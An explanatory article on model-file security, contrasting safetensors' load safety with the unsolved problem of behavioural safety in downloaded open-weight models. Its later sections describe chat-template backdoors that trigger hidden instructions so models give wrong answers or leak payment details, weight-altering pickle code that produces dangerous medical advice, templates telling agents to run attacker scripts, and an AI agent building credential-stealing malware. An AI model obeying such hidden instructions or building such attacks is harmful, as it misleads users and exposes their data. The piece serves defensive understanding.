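# Why a weight file that is safe to load can still hold an unsafe model

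## What a model download contains and the two questions to ask of it

An open-weight model is a machine-learning model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, adapt it and pass it on. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on opening model files securely, explains that engineers and companies reuse models other people trained because training from scratch takes a lot of money and computing power. They then depend on files from strangers, which can do harm in two ways. Opening a file can run an attacker's program on the user's computer. A file can also open safely but contain a model that does harm when used, for instance by writing code with a security hole.

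Developers used to share most weights as pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them. In 2022 the company Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds numbers and a short description of them, but no executable code. The new format addresses the danger of opening a file, but it barely affects what the model does afterwards.

### The parts of a download

A model download is usually a folder. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-3B Files* shows a typical one, for a small language model from Meta with about 3 billion weights. Two safetensors files, of 4.6 and 1.4 gigabytes, hold the weights and make up almost all of the folder's size. The folder also contains a configuration file of 838 bytes, several tokenizer files (the largest is 8.7 megabytes), a file of 185 bytes with default settings for generating text, a license, a usage policy and a readme.

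The folder usually contains no program that runs the network. Weights are arrays of numbers, called tensors, with names and shapes, and they do nothing until software multiplies them together in the right order. This software, called the architecture code, normally comes from a library the user has already installed, such as Hugging Face's Transformers. Most programs that run models accept only a known list of architectures and have a separate loader for each, according to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a guide to these folders. A model with an unusual design may come with its own code, which Transformers will run only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". The option is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

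Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how the library loads a model. The library first reads the configuration, which records details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and picks the matching architecture code. It then builds a network of that shape and fills it with random numbers. At this point the model accepts input and produces output, but the output is meaningless. Finally, the library replaces the random numbers with the downloaded weights.

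A model with random weights generates noise, and loading the trained weights makes it useful. The trained weights also determine whether it is well-behaved or harmful, so two downloads with identical code and configuration files can behave very differently.

Two more parts are used when the model answers. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number that the network can process. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The tokenizer then turns the answer's numbers back into text.

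A language model of this kind only continues a sequence, so a conversation has to be converted into one. A small program called the chat template does this. It takes the list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the assistant or the "system" (standing instructions about how to act), and writes them out as one text with markers showing who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that were derived from the same base model but need different markers. Such models perform far worse with the wrong markers.

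Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the template in a safetensors download sits outside the weight file, usually in the tokenizer's configuration file or in a file of its own. Each time the model answers, the template runs before the user's message reaches the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) made models misbehave by changing only the template, not the weights. A user who examines only the weight file therefore misses a program that shapes every answer.

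### How models reach their users

Turning a model in a computer's memory into a file is called serialization, and reading it back is deserialization. One program writes the file and another reads it, so the two must agree on a format. The format determines what a file can make the program reading it do. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that most formats used for models allow a file to carry code that runs during deserialization.

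Most of the traffic goes through model hubs, websites for uploading and downloading models. Hugging Face runs the best-known one, a collection of version-controlled folders called repositories. When Casey and colleagues queried it in August 2024, it listed 996,939 model repositories. Düzgün's malware scan in late November 2026 covered 3,273,389. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people used the platform.

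The account that uploads a model often belongs to someone who had no part in training it. Developers typically release weights at full precision, and other people then make smaller copies by quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Many of these copies use GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and chat template into a single file. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on the Hugging Face hub in April 2026, and describe volunteers as the main source of the quantized files that people run. Unsloth, a community account that publishes such copies, had become the third-largest source of derived models on the hub by summer 2026, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

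Taking down a model's original repository also doesn't remove the copies other people have made. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) followed models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Other people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and there were roughly 1,800 compressed versions of one account's 192 originals.

Quantization deliberately changes a model's weights, so a quantized copy is not the same model as the original it is named after. The copy usually behaves similarly, but test results for the original are only indirect evidence about the copy, and whoever made it could have changed anything else too.

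### Backdoors and triggers

Some harmful behavior is easy to notice. If a model helps with any request, however dangerous, anyone can find this out by asking. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is behavior that someone hid in a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. The trigger is whatever meets that condition, such as a phrase in the request or a circumstance the model can infer from its input. Without the trigger, the model may work as well as a clean one.

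Attackers can put a backdoor into the weights by slipping examples into the training data, by training a finished model further, or by editing the numbers directly. All three methods produce weights with the same shapes and names as a clean model's, so a format that stores only numbers will store them too. Researchers have built backdoored language models, called sleeper agents, to study them.

### Load safety and behavioral safety

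Load safety means that opening a file does not run code chosen by whoever made it. For example, a repository may contain weights in safetensors along with custom architecture code. Transformers does not run that code by default, but with `trust_remote_code` on, it runs the code with the same access to the computer as the user's own programs. The weight file is harmless to open in both cases; the risk comes from the custom code. Whether a model is safe to load therefore depends on which files are opened, by which program and with which settings.

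An engineer can at least hope to settle whether a file is safe to load. The answer depends on the file's format and the code that reads it, and an engineer can inspect both without knowing what the numbers in the file mean.

Behavioral safety means that the running model does not produce specified harmful outputs or actions on the inputs it will receive. It is a property of the function from inputs to outputs that the weights compute. To define it precisely, someone must specify two sets: *H*, the outputs or actions that count as harmful, and *X*, the inputs the model will receive in use. The model is behaviorally safe with respect to *H* and *X* if, for every input *x* in *X*, its answer falls outside *H*. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same input can lead to different answers. A more realistic definition therefore requires the probability of an answer in *H* to stay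 below some small bound for every *x* in *X*.

The words "for every" carry most of the difficulty. Suppose a backdoor responds to one input in a million. Averaged over all inputs, the model's rate of harmful answers is tiny, yet on the trigger the rate may be close to 100 percent, and the attacker decides when the trigger arrives. Nor can anyone run through *X* and check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 different sequences of just 20 tokens, and real prompts run much longer. (Most of those sequences are gibberish, but if strangers can type into the model, gibberish belongs in *X*.)

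Both sets also depend on how the model is used. A bank's customer-service assistant and a security team's research tool could run the same weights, and an answer that is a serious failure for the bank might be what the security team needs. The chat template processes the user's message before it reaches the network, so changing the template also changes the behavior that users get from the same weights.

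Either property can hold without the other. For the table, let *H* be working help with a cyberattack.

| | Behaves safely | Behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe to load** | A film-review classifier in safetensors that can answer only "positive" or "negative" | A chat model in safetensors whose maker removed its refusals |
| **Unsafe to load** | The same classifier in a pickle file to which someone added code | The same chat model in a pickle file to which someone added code |

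A beginner can train this kind of classifier by following Hugging Face's *Quickstart*. It may misjudge a review, but its range of outputs is too narrow to include an answer in *H*. Behavioral safety is therefore about as easy to achieve here as it can be, and harder for a chat model, which can write anything.

Chat models without refusals are also common. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" were on the Hugging Face hub in July 2026. These models need no malware or hidden trigger. The maker changes the weights, says so on the label, and can save the result in any format, including safetensors.

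A malicious file can contain a harmless model, as in the lower left cell. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a toy file, a line of text saved as a pickle with an added instruction to run some extra (harmless) code. When a program opened the file, the extra code ran and the line of text came out intact. If the file held a model's weights instead of text, the victim would get a model that answers exactly as the clean one would, and would have no reason to suspect anything.

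Some uploads do not fit the table. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a supposed language model whose files were a program for stealing credentials. The upload contained no weights, so there was no model behavior to judge.

Whether a file is safe to load and whether the model in it is safe to use are separate questions, but evidence about one can bear on the other. A team that finds hostile code in a pickle file should distrust the weights too, because the code is evidence about whoever made the file. Finding no hostile code is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because an attacker who wants to change how a model behaves doesn't need code in the file and can use safetensors just as well.

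### A team with a file marked "Safe"

Suppose a team has downloaded an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), which take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The files are in the safetensors format and have a valid digital signature, and the hub shows a "Safe" label next to them. Before anyone uses the model, the team has to write down what it knows about it.

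The format, the signature and the scan label each cover something narrower than "the model". The format applies only to the weight files, not to the chat template or any code in the same folder. The signature connects certain bytes to the holder of a certain key. The label gives the result of a scan, and how useful it is depends on what the scan looked for. On the Hugging Face hub, for example, an antivirus program scans every file each time someone changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), a security study comparing several hubs, lists scans there for malware, unsafe pickle files and secrets such as passwords left in a file by mistake, along with scanners from outside companies.

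The team can already start on load safety. It can name the files, the program and version that will open them, and whether that program is allowed to run code from the folder. It has nothing to enter under behavioral safety yet, because nobody on the team has said which outputs would count as harmful or what inputs the model will face, and none of those three facts came from running the model.

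## What changing from pickle to safetensors guarantees

The team's weight files are in safetensors rather than pickle. How much that achieves is easiest to see from the way pickle works.

### Why opening a pickle can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects. It can save almost any object in a running program, from a list of names to a trained model, and restore it later. Numbers and text are simple to write down, but rebuilding an object of a type that a programmer defined requires that type's code. A pickle file therefore contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and the program that opens the file carries them out.

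*PickleBall* describes how pickle loads a file. A small interpreter reads the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. Most instructions do routine things like putting a number on the stack. Some import a Python function by name. Others take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and put the result back. When the instructions end, the item on top of the stack is the loaded object.

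In a harmless model file, the function typically reassembles a tensor, and its arguments give the tensor's shape and the location of its data. But the file supplies the function's name and arguments, and the interpreter will call any function that Python can import, including functions that run commands on the computer. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards is too late to prevent it. Security researchers have publicized this danger since 2011, and Python's documentation warns that the pickle module "is not secure".

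PyTorch, the main library for developing models, still saves files with pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows that such a file is a ZIP archive that mainly contains a folder of raw numbers and a file of pickle instructions for putting them together. The numbers make up nearly all of a large model's file. An attacker would put code in the pickle instructions.

### What weights_only restricts

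In 2022 PyTorch's developers added a loading mode called `weights_only`, which has been the default since version 2.6. In this mode PyTorch uses its own pickle interpreter, which cannot import anything while it reads a file. When an instruction names a function or a type, the interpreter checks the name against a short list of permitted ones and stops with an error if it isn't there. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the list contains tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few basic containers.

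The contributor mikaylagawarecki announced the new default in *BC-Breaking Change* and expected it to improve safety "incrementally". The announcement cites a case at ByteDance, where an intern attacked a large training run, partly by putting code into checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). So files from inside a company can be dangerous too, as well as those from strangers on the internet.

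The improvement is incremental because PyTorch still follows instructions in the file, though far fewer of them. Its documentation says that `weights_only` mode does not protect against files designed to crash or overload a program, and that a file might still corrupt the computer's memory. Researchers have also found ways around the restriction. OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that a file could run code even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.6, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. In January 2026 another entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286*, described a file that could corrupt memory in this mode and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10, so a team using version 2.8 would have the safer default but still be exposed to it.

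Some legitimate models also need functions that are not on the list. *PickleBall* analyzed 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4 percent), at least one model would not load under the default list. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. A user who gets the error can add the missing function to the list or turn the restriction off, but PyTorch's error message advises doing either only if the user trusts the source. Some libraries make this choice for the user. For example, the language-processing library flair turns the restriction off in its own loading function because its models would otherwise fail to load.

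### The safetensors file, byte by byte

A safetensors file contains no such instructions. According to Hugging Face's format documentation, *Crate safetensors*, a file consists of the header's length, the header, and the data. The header is written in JSON, a text format for labeled information.

The tests for Hugging Face's loader include a file that holds one 2-by-2 matrix. Here is a version of that file that holds the matrix [[1,0],[0,1]] as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

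| Bytes, counting from 0 | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 60, which is the length of the header in bytes |
| 8 to 67 | `{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` |
| 68 to 83 | The numbers 1, 0, 0 and 1, at four bytes each |

The header gives the tensor's name ("test"), the type of number (F32, meaning 32-bit decimals), the shape, and the positions where the tensor's data starts and ends, counted from the beginning of the data part. A real model's header has an entry like this for every tensor. It may also include free-form notes, which can only be text. (Hugging Face's own software adds spaces to the header until its length is a multiple of eight, so a file it saved would have 88 bytes instead of 84.)

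The loader's source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, contains the rules that a file must satisfy:

1. The header length is at most 100,000,000 bytes, and the file is long enough to contain a header of that length.
2. The header is valid text and valid JSON, and every tensor's entry gives a known number type, a shape and two positions.
3. The first tensor starts at position 0, and every other tensor starts exactly where the one before it ends.
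4. Each tensor takes up exactly as many bytes as its type and shape require. Four numbers of 32 bits each need 128 bits, or 16 bytes.
5. The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

The fifth rule requires the file to have exactly 8 + *N* + *e* bytes, where *N* is the length of the header in bytes and *e* is the position where the last tensor ends. In the example, that is 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes. The loader rejects the file if it is even one byte longer or shorter.

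The size limit stops an attacker from making a program process an enormous header. The third rule prevents a small file from filling a computer's memory. Without it, a header could list thousands of tensors that all point to the same few bytes, and a program that copied each one would need far more memory than the file's size suggests. One of Hugging Face's tests checks that the loader rejects a file in which ten tensors point to the same 16 bytes. The fifth rule prevents people from attaching other material to the end of a file, which was possible until an audit found the problem.

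None of these steps carries out an instruction from the file. The loader treats the name "test" as a label and never looks for a function by that name. Safetensors therefore gives a stronger guarantee than `weights_only`, which depends on a list of permitted functions and a bug-free interpreter. The safetensors loader could have bugs too, but it has much less code to check. Hugging Face put it at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for the software behind HDF5, an older format for scientific data.

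### The audit of March 2023

Before making safetensors their default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI hired the security company Trail of Bits to review it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes the review, which two consultants carried out from March 20 to 24. They read the code, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved random tensors and checked that the same tensors came back. They wanted to know whether an attacker could use the library to run code or crash a program, whether the library checked its input well enough, and whether its tests and specification were adequate.

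The consultants examined one version of one library and did not examine any models, so their report gives no evidence about whether any particular set of weights is safe to use.

They reported ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three "informational" and one of undetermined severity. They rated the library's memory safety and error handling as strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak.

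The most notable problem was that the loader then did not check whether the last tensor ended where the file did, so anyone could add data after the last tensor and the safetensors file would remain valid. The consultants used this to make files that were valid in two formats at once, including a safetensors file that was also a model in the format of Keras, another machine-learning library. One program could load such a file as a harmless model and another could load it as a backdoored one. The PDF of the consultants' report is also a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face fixed the problem by adding the fifth rule above.

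Another finding was about headers that list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects them, but many JSON readers keep either the first entry or the last, so two other programs could load different tensors from one file. Hugging Face changed the documentation to forbid duplicate names and warn that some readers may not enforce this. It can't fix other people's software, so the format's guarantees depend partly on which program opens the file. Even the official loader doesn't enforce the documented rule that a header must start with an opening brace, because the code for that check is switched off.

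The finding of undetermined severity was in the tool that converts pickle files to safetensors. The tool has to open a pickle to convert it, and it did so without restriction, so a malicious file could run code on the machine doing the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. A team that plans to convert a pickle for safety should therefore do so on an isolated machine. The converted file will contain whatever numbers the pickle produced, and the conversion is no evidence that the model is safe.

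When the consultants checked the fixes on April 26, they counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The remaining problem was that the library accepts tensors with no numbers in them. Hugging Face had banned these, then allowed them again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

One of the nine "resolved" problems remains because Hugging Face only documented it. The loader does not check the numbers in a tensor, so they can include infinity or "not a number", a special value for an undefined result.

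EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The review took only two person-weeks, but the library is small and the question was narrow, so the result is good evidence for load safety. Later versions of the code include the fixes. The consultants also recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary format and starting each file with a signature identifying its type, but neither has happened.

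### How many models still use pickle

*PickleBall* and a more recent study both counted pickle files on the Hugging Face hub. *PickleBall* examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, ten times over about two years. At the last count, in March 2025, 44.9 percent of the repositories contained a pickle model, and 21 percent of models were available only as pickles. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month and those with both formats 1.7 billion times. Downloads of pickle models were still rising.

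A download from a repository with both formats may not involve the pickle. Transformers loads the safetensors file if it can read the format, and uploaders often keep the pickle only for older software. The 1.7 billion figure is therefore an upper limit on how often people in that group opened a pickle, and the true number is probably far lower.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the more recent count. It covers 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 percent) contained pickle models, 9,544 in total. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

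The difference between 45 percent and 9 percent does not measure how far pickle's share fell in a little over a year, because the two studies used different samples and methods. *PickleBall* sampled popular repositories of any age, many of them older than safetensors, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. *PickleBall* identified pickles by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues used the hub's scan results and tested the files that had none. The figures still suggest that most people who publish a popular model today avoid pickle, and that many older pickle files remain in use.

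In April 2026, safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which now holds the trademark and the code repository. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for distributing models on the company's hub and says that the file format did not change. Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. That could matter more than the change of ownership, since pickle is still in use in large part because PyTorch saves models with it by default.

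The Linux Foundation's press release *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) says the contribution will help "build trusted agentic solutions", meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The format can support only part of that goal, because it affects how the weights load but not how the system behaves.

### Why the loader accepts good and bad weights alike

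The loader's five rules concern only the header and the length of the file. If two files have the same header and the same amount of data, the loader will therefore accept both or reject both, whatever numbers the data contains.

The 84-byte file from before holds the matrix *A* = [[1,0],[0,1]]. Suppose a second file holds *B* = [[1,0],[0,−1]] instead, with the same name, number type, shape, and start and end positions for its data. The two headers are then identical, and both files pass every check. The files differ in only one of their 672 bits, which stores the sign of the last number.

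A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix like these. For the input (1,1), the results are:

- *A* gives (1×1 + 0×1, 0×1 + 1×1) = (1, 1).
- *B* gives (1×1 + 0×1, 0×1 − 1×1) = (1, −1).

Suppose the second number is a danger score, and a program blocks a request when the score is above zero. The program blocks this request with *A* but lets it through with *B*. Both matrices give (1,0) for the input (1,0), however, so someone who tested them only on inputs with a zero in second place would never find a difference.

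The same reasoning applies to the team's model, which has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits of data. There are therefore 2^128,000,000,000 different files with the same header, and the loader accepts all of them. They include the original model, every version that someone has trained further or backdoored without changing the names, shapes or number type, and an immense number of files that contain only noise. One of Hugging Face's tests saves a file with the layout of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but with every weight set to zero. The file loads without an error, as it should, although a model with those weights would give every possible next token the same probability.

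After the loader finishes, PyTorch compares the tensors with the network it has built and can report that all keys (the tensors' names) matched. This check catches a file for a different architecture. It would not distinguish *A* from *B* either.

A stricter loader could reject infinities and undefined values, as the audit's finding suggests. That would catch some broken files, but not a −1 that should have been 1, because real networks contain many negative weights. Detecting that error requires either a trusted copy to compare the file with or a way to judge what the whole network does, and a file format provides neither. Pickle doesn't check the values either. Safetensors does stop files from running code, which is what its designers set out to do.

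### Weights that change while loading

Safetensors does protect a model's behavior in one way, by preventing the file from running code that changes the model as it loads. Pickle files can run such code, as Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2024 in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*. The researchers added code to a pickle file containing an ordinary copy of GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and the code altered a small part of the weights during loading. The resulting model gave dangerous medical advice. The additions increased the file's size by less than 0.1 percent.

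In this kind of attack, the weights stored in the file are unmodified. An analyst who extracted them and compared them with the original model would find no difference, because the change happens only in the memory of the computer that loads the file. The code can also act differently on different computers, so two people could load the same file and get different models. Trail of Bits recommended using models only from trusted organizations and switching to safer formats such as safetensors.

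A safetensors file contains no code that could change the weights, and the loader returns the stored bytes as they are. The user's software may convert them afterwards, for instance to a lower precision, but it does so on the user's instructions. The team can therefore study the weights separately from the loading process. If they test the model today and a colleague loads the same file next month, both start from the same numbers. With a pickle file, they would first have to work out what its instructions do.

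The protection covers only the safetensors file. Trail of Bits points out that a malicious pickle doesn't have to contain a model, since its code can alter other models that the same program has loaded. Custom architecture code from the download folder could do this too. The team can write in its notes on load safety that opening the weight files with Hugging Face's loader runs no code from those files and puts the stored numbers into memory unchanged. It should add that this holds only if the program doesn't also open a pickle or run code from the folder.

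## Checking the code and templates that come with the weights

The team can't assume that what it knows about its safetensors files also applies to the custom model code or chat template that may come with them. Custom code can take over the computer that runs it, and a template can change the model's answers without changing any weights.

### Custom code runs with the user's permissions

A configuration file can set the number of layers in a model, but it can't define how a new kind of layer works. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that researchers who invent a new layer publish Python code with the weights so that users don't have to rewrite it themselves. That code runs with the user's own access to the computer, so it can read files, pick up saved passwords and send data over the network.

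Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 percent, including those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. Developers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. Without changing the weights, an attacker can copy a good model, change its code and upload the result as an improved version, or take over an account that people already trust.

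Custom code can also reintroduce pickle. The researchers ran Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, and it flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 65 percent of the weaknesses it classified concerned unsafe deserialization. These are mostly risky habits rather than attacks, but someone who loads safetensors weights through such code may unknowingly open a pickle in the same run.

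The team can quickly check whether its model needs code from the folder by loading it with `trust_remote_code` off. If the model loads, Transformers should not need that code.

### When the permission check fails

That setting protects the user only if the library enforces it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described several ways to bypass it in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. People download the library about 7 million times a month.

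A model in the diffusers library usually consists of several networks, and code called a pipeline passes data between them. The library includes many pipelines, but a repository can supply its own. When a user loaded a model, one part of the library downloaded the files and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not allowed. Another part then chose which pipeline code to load and ran it without checking again. If the second part found custom code that the first had missed, that code ran without the user's permission.

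The public register of software flaws has three entries for this problem, each with a severity score out of 10:

- The two parts used slightly different rules to recognize custom code, so the check could overlook a file that the loader would run (8.8).
- The library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and the repository could change in between. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in tests, and users who already had all the files were not exposed (7.5).
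- The check looked in the wrong place, or did not happen at all, when the pipeline came from a different repository than the model or when the model was already on the user's disk (8.8).

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* adds that code could run even for users who had explicitly refused permission. In at least one variant, those users still got a working pipeline, so nothing looked wrong.

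In these cases, the library ran the pipeline's Python code, which specified how to assemble the weights. The weights were in separate folders, and the library would have run the code whether they were in safetensors or pickle format. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released around May 1, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

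Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. It affects users who have already allowed a repository's code to run. Some loading routes could fetch a newer version of the code than the one the library had started with, print a warning and run it anyway. A team that reads the code before allowing it should therefore also pin the revision, which means telling the library to use one exact version of the repository. Otherwise the library may run code that the team hasn't read.

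### The credential-stealing repositories of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, a new account uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model to Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, the model's configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files. Those files collected passwords and access keys from the computer and sent them to a repository the attacker controlled. The attacker put code in three places, and a different safeguard covers each.

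| Where the code was | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Python files named in the configuration | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off |
| Two pickle files | PyTorch 2.6 or later with `weights_only` on |
| The chat template | Software that runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment, as Transformers does |

Requiring safetensors would have protected only against the pickle files. The Python files ran before the library read any weights, so the weight format didn't affect them. Five hours later the same account published a second fake model, named after the Mistral family, with no weights at all. It contained no pickle for a scanner to find, and the hub showed no warning.

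An AI agent had built the attack and tested it on its own machine, and the test leaked the agent's keys to the public repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent anything back from a real victim.

### How a template changes a model's answers

The template in that attack was designed to escape its sandbox, but a template can also do harm from inside the sandbox. Chat templates are usually written in Jinja, a small language for producing text, with conditions and loops. A template can therefore check the user's message for a phrase and add text when the phrase appears. Elliott (2026), in *The Program You Never Read*, points out that a template runs on every prompt for as long as someone uses the model, whereas code in a pickle runs when the file is loaded.

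Fogel and colleagues built their backdoors this way. Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, and let *p* be a hidden instruction. The modified template *T′* then works as follows:

- If *m* does not contain the trigger, *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*).
- If *m* contains the trigger, *T′*(*m*) is *p* followed by *T*(*m*).

Without the trigger, the weights receive exactly the same text as before, so a test that never includes the trigger can't reveal the backdoor, however many questions it contains. With the trigger, the model receives the instruction as a system message, which developers train models to prioritize. The user doesn't see this message in the chat window.

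The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, which separate the effect of the template from the effect of the trigger phrase. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
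|---|---|---|
| **Original template** | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| **Modified template** | 95.8% | 7.2% |

The difference between 96.0 and 95.8 percent is one question out of 500, and is presumably noise from the software, since the model received the same text in both conditions. Across all 18 models, accuracy averaged 89.6 percent with the original template and 14.8 percent with the modified template and the trigger. With only the modified template or only the trigger, the largest change averaged 1.7 percentage points.

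Many of the wrong answers would be easy to miss. Llama 3.1 8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*, in the same confident style as its correct answers.

Bigger models were easier to misuse. In the Llama family, accuracy with the trigger present was 19.2 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. The effect was smallest on Qwen3 4B, which still got 67.6 percent right. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, though they say their study does not establish the cause. All of the models are more than a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

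Switching to a different inference engine, the software that runs a model, would probably not stop the modification from working. The researchers ran all 18 models on llama.cpp and three of them on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang as well. For those three, triggered accuracy was between 2 and 10 percent on every engine. Three models are a small sample, but there is good reason to expect this result, because each engine runs the template before the model processes anything, so the model gets the same altered text.

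Hidden instructions can do more damage when a model acts as an agent, using tools on the user's behalf. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a modified template and a fake payment card. In all four runs with the trigger, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing to that server in the three runs without the trigger. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the template got two models to carry out the attacker's goal in 61 and 69 percent of triggered attempts, and a third in 19 percent. Without the trigger, no model did so in more than 0.8 percent of attempts.

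Existing defenses for agents did not help much. They are designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside material that the agent reads, such as a web page or email. The template's instruction does not arrive in that material. One defense reduced how often a model followed the attack from 83 to 36 percent, but it also left the agent unable to complete any of its normal tasks.

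### Why a sandbox can't judge an instruction

In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, placed no restrictions on templates, so a template could execute commands on the computer. The developers fixed this by putting templates in a sandbox, where a template can compare and combine pieces of text but can't open files or start programs. Software can enforce these limits without understanding what the text means.

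The backdoor uses only permitted operations. Suppose one template adds the sentence "Answer in the user's language" to certain conversations, and another adds "Give a wrong answer." Both only compare and insert text, and neither affects the computer itself. The harm depends entirely on what the added sentence gets the model to do. Fogel and colleagues say that judging this effect is a fundamentally harder problem than restricting code. Systems with the 2024 fix are still exposed to the backdoor.

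A sandbox can therefore provide load safety for the template, but not behavioral safety for the model.

The scans on the Hugging Face hub did not detect the change either. Fogel and colleagues temporarily uploaded several models with backdoored templates. They document one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which the hub scanned without raising a flag. The hub's scanners look for malware and unsafe loading instructions, and these templates contained neither.

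The researchers had informed Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate changes. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, answered that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

### The malicious models Malspark found

In November 2026 the same idea appeared in real attacks. Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts in a scan of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories. The scan included 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The five models had 2,428 downloads, but fewer people may have been affected because one person can download a model more than once.

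Two of the models had a Windows program for controlling a victim's computer hidden at the end of the file, after the last tensor. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that its header lists, so they ignored the addition. The templates in these two models added an instruction that made the model start every reply with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program. The other three models had no hidden program, but their templates included an instruction for any agent with access to the command line to download a script and run it. In both cases, loading the model did nothing by itself. Someone had to run the command or have given an agent permission to run commands.

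Safetensors blocks only one half of this method. Nobody can attach a program to the end of a safetensors file, because the loader rejects a file that its tensors do not fill exactly. (Someone can still hide data in the weights themselves, and Düzgün mentions a 2021 study that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's numbers.) The other half, which uses the template, also applies to safetensors models because they come with the same kind of template in a separate file. Safetensors would have kept the program out of two of the five weight files and made no difference to the other three models.

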